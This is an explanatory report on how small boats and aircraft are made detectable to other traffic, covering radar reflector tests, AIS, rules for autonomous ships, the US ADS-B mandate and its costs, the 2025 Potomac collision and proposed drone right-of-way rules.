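After the encounter, the officer told the lookout that yachts often sail without lights to save their batteries and rely on ships' radars to detect them. The radar had not detected this yacht, and the crew had noticed her because of her lights.

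MAIB faulted both the ferry and the yacht. The yacht's plastic masthead light was as old as the boat, and plastic lenses cloud with age. A radio call or a flare might have alerted the ferry in time. But until six minutes before the encounter, the ferry was on course to pass half a mile clear. It then began a slow turn that may have looked like an attempt to give way.

The recommendations were similarly divided. Two concerned the ship, covering lookouts' glasses and night vision on the bridge, and two concerned the yacht, covering better lifejackets and a warning to sailors that many reflectors do little. None was for better radar. In a flyer, MAIB (2007) urged yacht owners to fit the best reflector "they can afford".

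MAIB's database recorded 87 hazardous incidents and 14 collisions between yachts and merchant ships in open sea in the ten years before the loss. In one of the incidents, in August 2000, the same ferry turned towards another yacht south of the Isle of Wight but managed to turn away in time. Its crew later apologised by radio, explaining that they had "lost" the yacht off the radar. In Australia, ATSB's *Bulk carrier and sailing vessel collide off Newcastle, New South Wales* (2006) attributes a 2005 collision mainly to a poor lookout and the yacht's poor visibility on radar.

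Vessels that detect each other can still collide. In 2003 the crews of the yacht Wahkuna and the container ship P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci saw each other's vessels on radar in thick fog but misjudged what the other was doing. The vessels collided and the yacht sank, but its crew survived in a liferaft.

### What the reflector tests found

MAIB then paid QinetiQ to test the radar reflectors that British yachtsmen could buy. Luke (2007) describes the tests of nine devices in *Performance investigation of marine radar reflectors on the market*. He turned each one through a full circle in a chamber lined with radar-absorbing material and measured the echo at every degree, first upright and then tilted to imitate a heeling yacht.

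A reflector can return a strong echo in one direction and almost none in the next, so peak figures are misleading. The table instead gives the minimum echoing area the device maintains all the way round, apart from gaps narrower than 10 degrees. The draft standard at the time required at least 7.5 m² on this measure, at up to 20 degrees of heel for an ordinary sailing yacht.

| Device | Price | Weight | Upright | Heeled 15° |
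|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastimo 16-inch plates, "catch rain" | £16 | 0.65 kg | 0.81 m² | 0.43 m² |
| Plastimo 4-inch tube | £40 | 0.9 kg | 0.95 m² | 0.11 m² |
| Davis Echomaster plates | £60 | Not given | 0.37 m² | 0.21 m² |
| Firdell Blipper 210-7 | £130 | 1.8 kg | 3.07 m² | 0.56 m² |
| Echomax 230 | £130 | 2.4 kg | 4.70 m² | 0.12 m² |
| Standard Tri-Lens | £130 | 2.5 kg | 2.13 m² | 1.04 m² |
| Large Tri-Lens | £300 | 5.5 kg | 3.36 m² | 2.16 m² |
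| Sea-Me (powered) | £500 | 0.4 kg | 42.57 m² | 10.15 m² |
| POLARef 11 | About £2,000 | About 5 kg | 6.06 m² | 7.33 m² |

None of the nine devices met the draft standard for an ordinary sailing yacht. The Sea-Me came closest among the products on general sale but fell to 4.35 m² at 20 degrees of heel. The POLARef, a radar calibration instrument that Luke included as a benchmark, narrowly missed the standard when upright. The Echomax, the only device with official approval under the older standard, lost 97% of its minimum echo when heeled.

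At 15 degrees, the £300 Tri-Lens had five times the echoing area of the £16 plates, so by the fourth-root rule a ship would pick it up at about 1.5 times the distance. The Tri-Lens cost nearly 19 times as much and weighed more than eight times as much.

That comparison understates the better device's advantage, because echoing area matters more in waves. Luke modelled a ship's radar 30 metres above the water, a reflector at 4 metres and a swell of about 1.5 metres. A 1 m² reflector had at least an even chance of showing up on any one sweep only between 2.6 and 3.1 nautical miles and between 4.6 and 9.1. Its chance was lower inside 2.6 miles, so a ship could detect the boat at a distance and lose it on the approach. With 2 m² or more, the chances inside two miles improved markedly. Luke therefore recommended a consistent 2 m² as a minimum. Only the three most expensive devices achieved this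 at 15 degrees of heel.

He also advised against fitting the poor reflectors, because they could give owners a false sense of security. The tube's minimum echo fell from 0.95 to 0.12 m² with one degree of tilt. MAIB cautioned that chamber measurements cannot reproduce a real sea or a particular ship's radar, but this affects the exact distances more than the ranking.

The Sea-Me did so well because it is an active reflector, which amplifies the radar pulse it receives and sends it back. It does not transmit the yacht's position, so it isn't a beacon in the sense used here, but it does draw on the yacht's limited battery power. It also responded only to X-band, the higher of the two radar frequencies that ships use. RYA's *Radar reflectors* notes that two British makers have since brought out new active models.

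The British government's current advice, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 349 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation safety* (2022), adopts the 7.5 m² standard but acknowledges that a reflector meeting it may be too big for boats under 15 metres. It recommends that their owners consider one built to the older, easier standard. In heavy rain, ships often switch from X-band radar to the lower-frequency S-band, which an X-band active reflector does not respond to. Some active reflectors now cover both. The agency warns that even a good reflector does not guarantee that a ship will see the boat, so the skipper has to keep a proper lookout too.

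### AIS for small craft

Class B AIS reached the market soon after the Ouzo was lost, and it avoids most of the weaknesses of radar reflectors. Its signal only has to travel one way, waves do not hide it, and the yacht's heeling has little effect on it. A set typically costs several hundred pounds. It also receives signals from other vessels, so the yacht's crew can see nearby ships on their own screen.

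Designers gave the Class B AIS sets on yachts a lower priority than the Class A sets on ships. All AIS sets share two radio channels, each divided into 2,250 time slots a minute, and thousands of yachts could crowd out the ships. The original Class B sets therefore transmit at 2 watts, compared with 12.5 for Class A. A yacht using one reports every 30 seconds when moving faster than two knots, while a ship under way reports every 2 to 10 seconds. A Class A set reserves its slots in advance, but an original Class B set listens for a gap and waits if it finds none. A newer version transmits at 5 watts and reserves slots, but a yacht at six knots still reports only every 30 seconds.

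The slower reports should still be frequent enough for collision avoidance. A ship at 19 knots takes about 16 minutes to cover five nautical miles, and a yacht ahead of it would send about 30 reports in that time. The ship would have plenty of warning even if half of them were lost.

The larger weakness is that a ship's crew can filter yachts' AIS signals off the screen. In a busy strait in summer, hundreds of yachts can fill the screen and hide a tanker the crew needs to see. IMO's 2004 standards for radar displays therefore require a way to filter out AIS targets that the crew has not selected. The standards give the target's class, A or B, as an example of what to filter by, so a watchkeeper can hide every unselected Class B target with one setting. The display must show that a filter is on, but the people on the yachts receive no notice.

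Some ships also have early AIS sets, which came with a small text panel that lists nearby vessels a few lines at a time. A ship whose AIS feeds only that panel is in much the same position as the Pride of Bilbao in 2006. A yacht owner can therefore buy a working beacon, switch it on and still not appear on the screen that the watchkeeper is looking at. A radar reflector avoids this problem because its echo goes into the ship's own radar picture, whatever the AIS settings.

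A ship that filters out beacon signals still has a duty to keep a lookout. But a yachtsman can't tell which ships are filtering, so it is safest to use the beacon in addition to lights, a reflector and a good watch. A yachtsman who trusts the beacon enough to watch less carefully loses some of its benefit.

### Ships without a crew

In May 2026 governments adopted the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the first worldwide rules for ships that steer themselves or are steered from shore. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The adopting resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. Every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is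 on board, and the people supervising the ship must be able to take over.

The navigation chapter keeps the existing division of work. An autonomous ship has to comply with the COLREGs, so it has the same lookout duty as any other ship, and a yacht or kayak without AIS keeps whatever priority it has now. The chapter adds a duty of "situational awareness", under which the navigation system should "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation", interpret it and predict what will happen next.

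The amount of monitoring a ship needs depends on its *operational envelope*, a description of its capabilities and limits that is part of the approval process. The chapter does not set a minimum detection distance, specify the smallest object a ship must detect, or mention AIS or small craft. Car regulators, by comparison, specify a dummy and the speeds at which a car must avoid it. One flag state could therefore require a ship to detect an unlit rowing boat at a mile, while another approves a ship that relies mainly on radar and AIS.

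Goal-based rules make sense while the technology is new, since a fixed number might be out of date within a few years or favour one maker's sensors. Some of what went wrong on the Pride of Bilbao would not affect a machine. A camera doesn't need 20 minutes to adapt to the dark, and it doesn't leave the bridge to look at a chart. But radar on a crewless ship picks up the same waves as radar on a ferry, and software that filters out this clutter can discard a small yacht as easily as a watchkeeper's settings can.

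The gap is clearer for hearing. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot currently interpret sound signals or radio calls, and that the Code sets no specific standard for either. A foghorn and a handheld radio are among the cheapest ways for a small boat to make itself known, and the Ouzo carried both. If a ship's computer cannot interpret them and nobody ashore is listening, they protect the boat less than they would near a crewed ship. The boat's owner may then feel pressed to buy a beacon, although no rule requires one.

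In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal commentary on the draft, Friedman (2026) objects that the Code deals more with risks to the ship's own systems than with risks those systems create for others. Friedman's examples concern spying and interference with coastal states' communications, but the criticism also applies to small craft. The adopted text partly addresses it by requiring designers to minimise threats to human life and other ships, though it doesn't turn that requirement into a test for detecting small boats.

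Others have suggested how to fill the gap. An article on MarineLink, a shipping news site, proposes a new annex to the COLREGs with numerical detection and stand-off distances for autonomous ships. It would also give these ships special lights and their own AIS label, so that other mariners can recognise them. VTT (2023), Finland's state research centre, has drawn up requirements for an electronic lookout, supported by four weeks of camera measurements at a pilot station.

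Trials show that autonomous ships can avoid other vessels at least some of the time. *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), by ClassNK, Japan's ship classification society, describes a programme in which ferries, container ships and a tourist boat sailed commercial routes autonomously, with seafarers on board supervising throughout. The ships avoided other vessels, including fishing boats at work. A successful demonstration does not establish a miss rate, which a regulator would need to set a threshold.

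Some autonomous vessels are small and hard to see. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting scheme for safety incidents, advises mariners to keep a good lookout for them and to check AIS to identify them. Human mariners therefore have to look for these vessels, even though the vessels carry beacons.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), ships should be able to replace AIS with a successor called VDES from January 2028. VDES carries more data and can authenticate messages, which makes false positions harder to send. It includes the AIS function, so existing Class B sets should remain detectable.

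IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary code, develop a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, each flag state decides how small a boat an autonomous ship must be able to detect.

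## How did aviation come to require position broadcasts, and who paid?

Since January 2020, the United States has required nearly all aircraft at high altitude or near busy airports to carry ADS-B Out, which transmits their position. No rule requires any aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions of others, whereas the AIS rule at sea makes ships receive as well as transmit. The FAA wrote the ADS-B Out requirement for the benefit of air traffic controllers, and other pilots benefit directly only if they buy a receiver.

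### Transponders

An ordinary radar echo shows a controller that something is there, but not what it is or how high it is flying. A transponder can supply both. An antenna on the ground sends a radio query, and the transponder replies with a four-digit code that the controller has assigned to the flight. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, so there are 4,096 possible codes. Newer transponders also reply with the aircraft's altitude in steps of 100 feet. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The method grew out of wartime equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

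For decades only controllers could use these replies. That changed after August 1986, when an Aeroméxico airliner and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people. The Piper's transponder did not report altitude. Congress then required larger airliners to carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that queries nearby transponders itself and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA required altitude-reporting transponders within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports. Airlines therefore paid for TCAS, while owners of small aircraft paid for the transponders it relied on.

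### How ADS-B differs

ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's identity and position without waiting for a query. The "dependent" in the name means that the controller depends on the aircraft's own navigation equipment. If that equipment is wrong, the controller sees the wrong position, whereas radar measures the position independently.

ADS-B is more precise than radar and updates more often. According to GAO, radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds, while ADS-B updates at least once a second. An airliner on approach at 140 knots covers about 72 metres a second, or 360 to 860 metres between radar updates.

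American aircraft can broadcast on either of two frequencies, though only one is allowed above 18,000 feet. A receiver tuned to one frequency misses aircraft on the other, so ground stations rebroadcast the messages from each frequency on the other. They also send out radar positions for aircraft that have a transponder but no ADS-B. A pilot with ADS-B In therefore gets a fairly complete picture of traffic wherever a ground station is in range, plus free weather reports on the lower frequency. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010), the regulation that created the mandate, states that the relayed radar positions are advisory and that nobody may use them to keep aircraft apart.

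In the same document, the FAA declined to require receivers. It said that the benefits of fitting them to every aircraft were "not substantiated" and that the technical standards were at an early stage, so a requirement would be premature. It did require each aircraft to broadcast whether it had a receiver (ADS-B In).

### Where the mandate applies

The current rule is section 91.225, in *Equipment, Instrument, and Certificate Requirements* on eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. American airspace has lettered classes. Class A starts at 18,000 feet, classes B and C surround the busier airports, and class E is most of the remaining controlled airspace.

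| Airspace | Most aircraft | Gliders, balloons and aircraft without an engine-driven electrical system |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Required | Required |
| Classes B and C, and above them up to 10,000 feet | Required | Required |
| Within 30 nautical miles of the listed busiest airports, up to 10,000 feet | Required | Exempt outside and below the class B and C areas |
| Class E at 10,000 feet or higher, except within 2,500 feet of the ground | Required | Exempt |
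| Class E at 3,000 feet or higher over the Gulf of Mexico, out to 12 nautical miles | Required | Required |

Pilots who stay below 10,000 feet over much of rural America do not need ADS-B, and GAO gives crop dusters as an example. Pilots without the device can also ask controllers, at least an hour ahead, for permission to enter airspace where it is required. Owners who install it must leave it on everywhere, even where the rule does not require them to have it.

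The FAA exempted the owners in the right-hand column from carrying a device that many of their aircraft could not power, but in return they need a controller's permission to enter the busiest airspace.

### What the mandate cost small-aircraft owners

The FAA knew that the rule would cost *general aviation*, which covers private, business and most other civil flying outside the airlines, more than it would gain. AVweb's *FAA Final Rule on ADS-B* reprints the relevant part of the regulation, which the FAA headed "General Aviation: High Equipage Costs With Little Benefit". The FAA had estimated that equipping these aircraft from 2012 to 2035 would cost between $1.2 billion and $4.5 billion and bring them benefits of up to $200 million, a sixth of the lowest cost.

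AOPA and other groups argued that small aircraft cause few of the delays that ADS-B was supposed to cut, so the airlines would get the gains. GAO told Congress in 2010 that the benefits the FAA counted included savings in fuel and time, which gives the argument some support. Even for aviation as a whole, the benefits might not have exceeded the costs. With future amounts discounted at 3% a year, the FAA's estimates ranged from a net gain of $2.29 billion to a net loss of $1.49 billion. At 7%, they ranged from a gain of $0.59 billion to a loss of $2.02 billion.

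The FAA considered limiting the rule to Class A and B airspace, which would have exempted many small aircraft. It decided against this because it wanted to retire some of its radars, and a controller without radar cannot see an aircraft that doesn't transmit. Retiring them would save about $1 billion. But the FAA expected the new ground stations and the remaining radars together to cost more than keeping the old radars, so the return had to come from better traffic control.

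The FAA did make the device cheaper by dropping its proposed requirement for *antenna diversity*, meaning one antenna on top of the aircraft and another underneath, so that the fuselage never blocks the signal. One antenna is enough for a ground station to receive the signal. The second mattered mainly for the proposed uses of ADS-B In, where the receiver is in another aircraft that may be higher up. Dropping it saved owners money but made the device work less well for other pilots.

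Prices then fell. By 2018 uAvionix, an American manufacturer, was selling a transmitter that replaces a wingtip light for about $1,850. A Garmin transponder with both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In listed at about $5,000. Installation could add a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so many owners of simple aircraft probably paid between $2,000 and $7,000 in all.

Those prices are hard to compare directly with the FAA's total, which included business jets and aircraft not yet built. In 2016 the FAA thought that up to 160,000 aircraft still needed the device. At $2,000 to $7,000 each, equipping all of them would cost roughly $0.3 billion to $1.1 billion. That is below the FAA's lowest estimate but still more than the $200 million of benefits, so by the FAA's figures these owners lost money even with the cheapest device.

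The figures leave out the value of ADS-B In to those who chose to buy it. Many private pilots did, because a portable receiver costs a few hundred dollars and shows weather as well as traffic on a tablet. Drone operators who now rely on ADS-B also benefit from transmitters that other people bought.

### Rebates and grants

The FAA offered aircraft owners rebates worth $10 million in total, less than 1% of its lowest estimate of general aviation's costs. According to General Aviation News (2016), there were 20,000 rebates, one per owner, available for a year or until they ran out. That was enough for one in eight of the aircraft that needed equipping. AOPA's *Final ADS-B rebate claimed* gives the amount as $500 each and says that only single-engine, fixed-wing piston aircraft qualified.

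Owners were slow to claim the rebates. The FAA had expected 12,000 reservations by April 2017, but FLYING Magazine's *ADS-B Rebate Program Sees Dwindling Interest* reported that the agency had processed only 5,008. In October 2018, the FAA offered the remaining 9,792 of its 20,000 rebates again. FAA (2019) reported that by May 2019 the rate of claims had doubled within a week to about 150 a day and fewer than 1,000 rebates were left. FAA's *ADS-B Rebates Going, Going, Gone* (2019) announced in October that owners had claimed all the rebates.

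The rebate was $500 in both rounds, so the approaching deadline probably did more than the money to get owners to participate. Still, AVweb's *ADS-B Rebate Program Ends* reported shortly before the deadline that only about 101,000 of an estimated 220,000 general aviation aircraft were equipped. Some of the others didn't need the equipment because they never fly where the rule applies. But AVweb also expected about 5,000 business aircraft to miss the deadline, and their owners could presumably afford the equipment.

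Australia was more generous than the United States. It already required ADS-B Out on aircraft flying by instruments, and in 2022 it set aside A$30 million to encourage owners of aircraft flying by sight to fit it voluntarily. The grant covered half the cost, up to A$5,000 per aircraft, so the budget could pay for at least 6,000 aircraft. Australia has roughly 16,000 registered aircraft, so the fund came to nearly A$2,000 for each, compared with about $45 for each general aviation aircraft under the American rebates. New Zealand extended its mandate to the rest of its transponder-mandatory controlled airspace at the end of 2022 and also gave owners grants towards the equipment.

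The Australian figure makes sense because a government that can't penalize owners has to offer them enough to change their minds. The FAA had a deadline, and it could leave most of the bill to owners who would otherwise lose access to the airspace.

### Military and government aircraft

The other big exemption went to government operators, which had plenty of money and electrical power. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 barred the FAA from requiring ADS-B Out equipment on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers. Section 91.225 also lets operators switch the equipment off, with FAA authorisation, during a "sensitive government mission" for defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement, if transmitting would compromise the mission or endanger people.

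There are good reasons for some exemption of this kind, since broadcasting would reveal the position of a surveillance flight or a bomber. But an exempt Army helicopter could fly through the airspace around a major airport, which exempt gliders have to avoid.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, at 8:48 p.m., an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet arriving from Wichita collided over the Potomac, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, which the National Transportation Safety Board published after a year's investigation.

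The helicopter was on a training flight with its ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons. Switching it on would not have helped, because investigators found that the unit didn't work, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The helicopter's transponder was replying, and the controller could see it on radar. The controller asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight. They said they did and took responsibility for keeping clear of it, a procedure called *visual separation*. In this report's terms, the crew became the sensing party, relying only on their eyes at night.

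The jet carried TCAS, but near the ground TCAS stops giving instructions to climb or descend, because a descent there could be fatal. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet. The jet had no ADS-B In. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB believes a working ADS-B Out on the helicopter and ADS-B In on the jet would have given the crews more time to act. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, says ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

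In its official finding of cause, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, for not reviewing the route or acting on earlier warnings, and for relying too much on pilots seeing each other. The gap between the route and the approach could be as little as 75 feet. A better route might have prevented the accident without new equipment on either aircraft.

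The exemption was therefore only part of the reason the jet's pilots got no direct warning. Even if the helicopter had been transmitting perfectly, the jet had no receiver, so the broadcast could have reached its pilots only through the controller, who already had the helicopter on radar. The faster updates might have helped the controller a little. The FAA had decided in 2010 not to require ADS-B In, which would have let the jet receive the broadcast directly.

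### The ROTOR Act

The NTSB's final report on the DCA collision again recommended ADS-B In, asking for it wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory (AvBrief, *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*). The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act to that effect in December 2025, and the House passed its own, broader bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The two chambers then negotiated for months, with military aircraft the hardest point, and had still not reached agreement by 18 November 2026, according to Daleo (2026), *Cruz Says Congress ‘Very Close’ to Finalizing ADS-B In Mandate*.

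Lawmakers announced a deal on the ROTOR Act on 7 December. Commercial, business, military and private aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry and use ADS-B In by 31 December 2031 (Walsh 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Larger aircraft would need a system built into the cockpit that gives audible and visual alerts (Daleo 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). Some others could use a portable receiver. Gliders that are exempt from transmitting would apparently be exempt from receiving too.

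The deal also narrows the exemption for sensitive missions. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR Act* (2026). The FAA would have a year to change its rules, and auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after.

None of this was law on 7 December. The committee leaders expected to attach the text to a large year-end package, probably the bill to fund the government, which Congress was likely to vote on that week. The package would then need the president's signature.

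### What a duty to receive changes

A mandate for ADS-B Out alone makes aircraft owners pay to be detectable without requiring other aircraft to carry the equipment to detect them. The owner of a small aircraft could spend $5,000 on a transmitter and still encounter an airliner whose crew had no way to receive its signal. Requiring ADS-B In makes the operators who receive the signals pay part of the cost, and it makes the transmitters people have already bought more useful.

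A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that every aircraft transmits and a share *q* of them, spread at random, can also receive. If two aircraft are on a collision course, the chance that at least one of the crews receives the other's position is

1 − (1 − q)²

If 30% of aircraft have receivers, the chance that at least one of two crews receives the other's broadcast is 51%, and the chance that both do is only 9%. If no aircraft have receivers, both chances are zero, however many have transmitters. If all aircraft have receivers, both chances are 100%, as long as the equipment works and the pilots pay attention to it.

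If one of the two aircraft doesn't transmit, the other crew's receiver can't pick it up directly, though a ground station may relay its radar position. The remaining safeguard is a receiver on the silent aircraft, which its crew can use to stay out of the way. A military crew that switches off ADS-B Out for secrecy can still use ADS-B In without revealing its position, because ADS-B In only receives. However, the Associated Press reports that the deal would exempt special high-security missions from the requirement to carry equipment for locating nearby aircraft.

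## Must crewed aircraft now broadcast so that drones can avoid them?

The American ADS-B mandate does not cover most of the low airspace that drone companies want to use. The United States has proposed that pilots who don't transmit lose their priority over drones. Britain has proposed making it compulsory to transmit. The European Union already requires it, but only in airspace that a member state has set aside for drones.

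### The American proposal

Under Part 107, the current US rules for small drones, a drone must give way to every other aircraft and its pilot must keep it in view, unless the FAA grants a waiver. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone trade association AUVSI, calls the waivers a patchwork that has kept companies from expanding. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to write permanent rules for flight beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late.

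Part 108 would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. It would also reverse the present order of priority. A Part 108 drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft, whose pilot would have to keep clear, unless one of four exceptions applied:

1. The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative.
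2. It is in class B or C airspace, around the busier airports.
3. It is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
4. It is over a "Category 5" area, the most densely populated kind on the FAA's scale.

A separate provision would require drones to detect and avoid aircraft that don't broadcast, but only in class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. The proposal would also create *shielded areas* within 50 feet of power lines, substations, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. A drone there would not have to yield to anyone if the infrastructure's owner had given permission.

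| Where they meet | Crewed aircraft that broadcasts | Crewed aircraft that doesn't | Must the drone be able to detect the second kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class B or C airspace, or over a Category 5 area | Drone yields | Drone yields | Yes |
| Take-off or landing at other airports and heliports | Drone yields | Drone yields | No |
| Shielded areas | Unclear | Crewed aircraft yields | No |
| Everywhere else | Drone yields | Crewed aircraft yields | No |

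The rules for smaller airports are hard to reconcile. A pilot without a transmitter who lands at a country airstrip would keep priority over a drone that can't detect the aircraft. The drone's operator could reliably comply only by staying away from the airstrip or by fitting sensors that the rule doesn't require.

Over open country, pilots without a transmitter have to avoid drones. If a delivery drone approached a hot-air balloon drifting over farmland at 300 feet, none of the exceptions would apply, so the balloonist would have to keep clear, even though a balloon can climb and descend but can't steer. In *Rulemaking Watch*, a survey of the public comments, Ambrose reports that balloonists, paraglider pilots and ultralight pilots all warned the FAA that they couldn't dodge a drone at short notice.

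The FAA rejected a general ADS-B Out requirement below 500 feet as "not tenable". It plans instead to define a cheap portable beacon that pilots could carry "solely to retain right-of-way" over Part 108 drones. The law would not require pilots to buy one, but in practice those who fly low would have to pay to keep the priority over drones that every pilot now has for free.

American pilots can't yet buy such a beacon. Under the proposal, it must transmit on 978 MHz, the lower of the two American ADS-B frequencies, and report position, altitude and speed to a set accuracy. According to GAO, the FAA has already written standards for a simple beacon for aircraft exempt from ADS-B Out, but no manufacturer has made one, partly because of the development cost.

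The prospects for a portable beacon are better this time. uAvionix already sells one called SkyEcho in other countries, where it transmits on 1090 MHz, and has built a 978 MHz prototype. NAAA's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out the objections of American crop-dusting firms. In a second submission in February 2026, NAAA estimated that a compliant SkyEcho could be on sale about six months after the FAA approves a standard. The Federal Communications Commission would also have to authorise it. If a final rule took effect sooner, pilots would lose priority over drones before they could buy the beacon they need to keep it.

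### The comments and the delay

The FAA counted about 3,100 comments on the proposal, more than half of which discussed the right of way. However, the official record, FAA (2025), showed 1,025,014 comments in January 2026, and Ambrose later put the number at roughly 1.9 million. The FAA's figure is close to the highest document number in the public file, which was 3,130 by mid-January. Bulk submissions of the same letter might explain the higher counts.

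Many commenters said that the rules would confuse pilots because the right of way would change from place to place. AOPA (2025), the private pilots' formal response, points out that population areas don't appear on pilots' charts and have no visible edges. A pilot could lose the right of way by flying from one suburb to the next without knowing it. Commenters on the other side told the FAA that sensors that detect non-broadcasting aircraft were prohibitively expensive and had not been shown to improve safety.

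On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for 14 days and asked seven questions. It asked whether suitable portable beacons existed, whether they could keep the pilot anonymous, and how soon they could reach the American market. It also asked whether they should meet the full ADS-B Out performance standard or the existing industry standard DO-282C, what the downsides of a beacon-failure warning were, and whether crewed aircraft could be detectable in any other way. None of the questions was about sensors on drones, although the FAA listed detect-and-avoid among the subjects that prompted the reopening.

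Failure warnings matter because, under the proposal, a pilot would lose priority as soon as the beacon stopped working. NAAA wants an audible alarm, since the best place for the beacon may be out of the pilot's sight. It adds that the need for an alarm shows the weakness of relying on one cheap device alone to make an aircraft detectable. According to Ambrose, the airline pilots' union worries that more alarms would distract crews and that pilots who trust the device may look out of the window less.

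Congress gave the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal to issue a final rule, which set the deadline at 7 December 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on 10 July, according to Ryan, and had not appeared by 3 December. Based on the public comments, Ambrose expects it to confirm the priority of crewed aircraft, at least in low airspace where drones and other aircraft mix. Until the rule takes effect, small drones must give way to all other aircraft.

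### Whether pilots can avoid drones

AOPA's main objection is that right of way has long depended on manoeuvrability. Pilots of powered aeroplanes give way to gliders, and everyone gives way to balloons, because less manoeuvrable aircraft can't easily get out of the way. Many drones can stop in mid-air, so under that principle they would have the lowest priority. The proposal would give them right of way over a crewed glider without a beacon.

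A pilot also has to see a drone before avoiding it. AOPA cites a 2017 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots. The chance of spotting a drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for hobby-sized drones. NAAA, using the same study, puts the chance of spotting even a large drone in time at under 10% for an aircraft at 125 knots, a typical crop-spraying speed.

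The study is a model, not a flight test, but simple geometry points the same way. A 2016 FAA circular gave 12.5 seconds as the time an average person needs to react to another aircraft. At 125 knots, or 64 metres a second, the aircraft covers

64 m/s × 12.5 s = 800 m

in that time. A drone one metre across, seen from 800 metres, looks as big as a 2.4-centimetre coin seen from 19 metres. The pilot would have to pick it out against fields and trees while also watching for wires.

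A duty to yield does little to prevent collisions when the pilot who must yield can't see the other aircraft, but it gives that pilot a strong reason to buy a beacon. The FAA seems to have recognised the problem. After an advisory committee recommended much the same rule in 2022, the FAA told GAO that the committee had not allowed for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B or for police and military aircraft flying with their transmitters off. It doubted whether these aircraft could give way. The 2025 proposal has exceptions that protect some of them, but a police helicopter with its transmitter off over a small town would still have to yield to a parcel drone.

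AOPA also argues that drone operators should, in fairness, pay for the equipment needed to use the airspace, as owners of crewed aircraft have repeatedly had to do. It calls it "stunningly inequitable" to make pilots buy beacons because sensors for drones are too expensive, heavy or power-hungry. It adds that aircraft owners pay taxes and fees into the federal aviation fund and drone operators don't. This last argument is weaker, since the fund largely pays for airports and air traffic control, which a drone flying from a shop's car park at 200 feet barely uses.

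The two sides are closer on beacons than their public statements suggest. AOPA supports the portable devices, promises to encourage members to buy them, and has asked for a subsidy like the earlier ADS-B rebate. It would also let a drone hovering for an inspection stay where it is, as long as the drone is highly visible. It objects to crewed aircraft losing priority because they lack a beacon, and to drones that rely only on beacons to detect aircraft. Portable beacons would suit the 17,000 or more aircraft without electrical systems, but AOPA expects that some owners will never buy one.

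AOPA also found that the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver for the proposed beacons. The beacons would transmit directly to other aircraft, not to the FAA's ground stations, and some drone operators might get their traffic data only from those stations. A glider pilot could then buy a beacon, switch it on and keep the legal right of way, but still not appear on the drone operator's screen.

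### Crop dusters and shielded areas

The rule on shielded areas is based on the idea that crewed aircraft stay away from power lines. The 2022 committee thought so, and the FAA wrote in its proposal that crewed flights "should be operating far enough away from powerlines" for a 50-foot zone to be safe.

Crop dusters fly close to power lines because they have to spray fields up to the edges. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) uses more than 30,000 flight logs that its pilots have given to Mississippi State University. A 2020 analysis of such logs found that spraying aircraft average 38 feet above the ground, including turns. NAAA estimates that they fly 24.4 million miles a year at that height over cropland. A 2024 University of North Dakota study, part of an FAA-sponsored research programme, found that crop dusters regularly pass within 25 feet of power lines. It estimated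 that they clear the lines by three to six feet on a typical climb out of a field.

The committee missed this partly because its evidence on low rural flying came from ADS-B records, when only about 10% of the crop-dusting fleet had ADS-B Out. Air traffic radar could not fill the gap, because it covers little below 500 feet. The aircraft that the rule would affect most were therefore largely missing from the data used to show they were rare. NAAA had no seat on the committee, although the committee's task included rules for crop spraying by drone.

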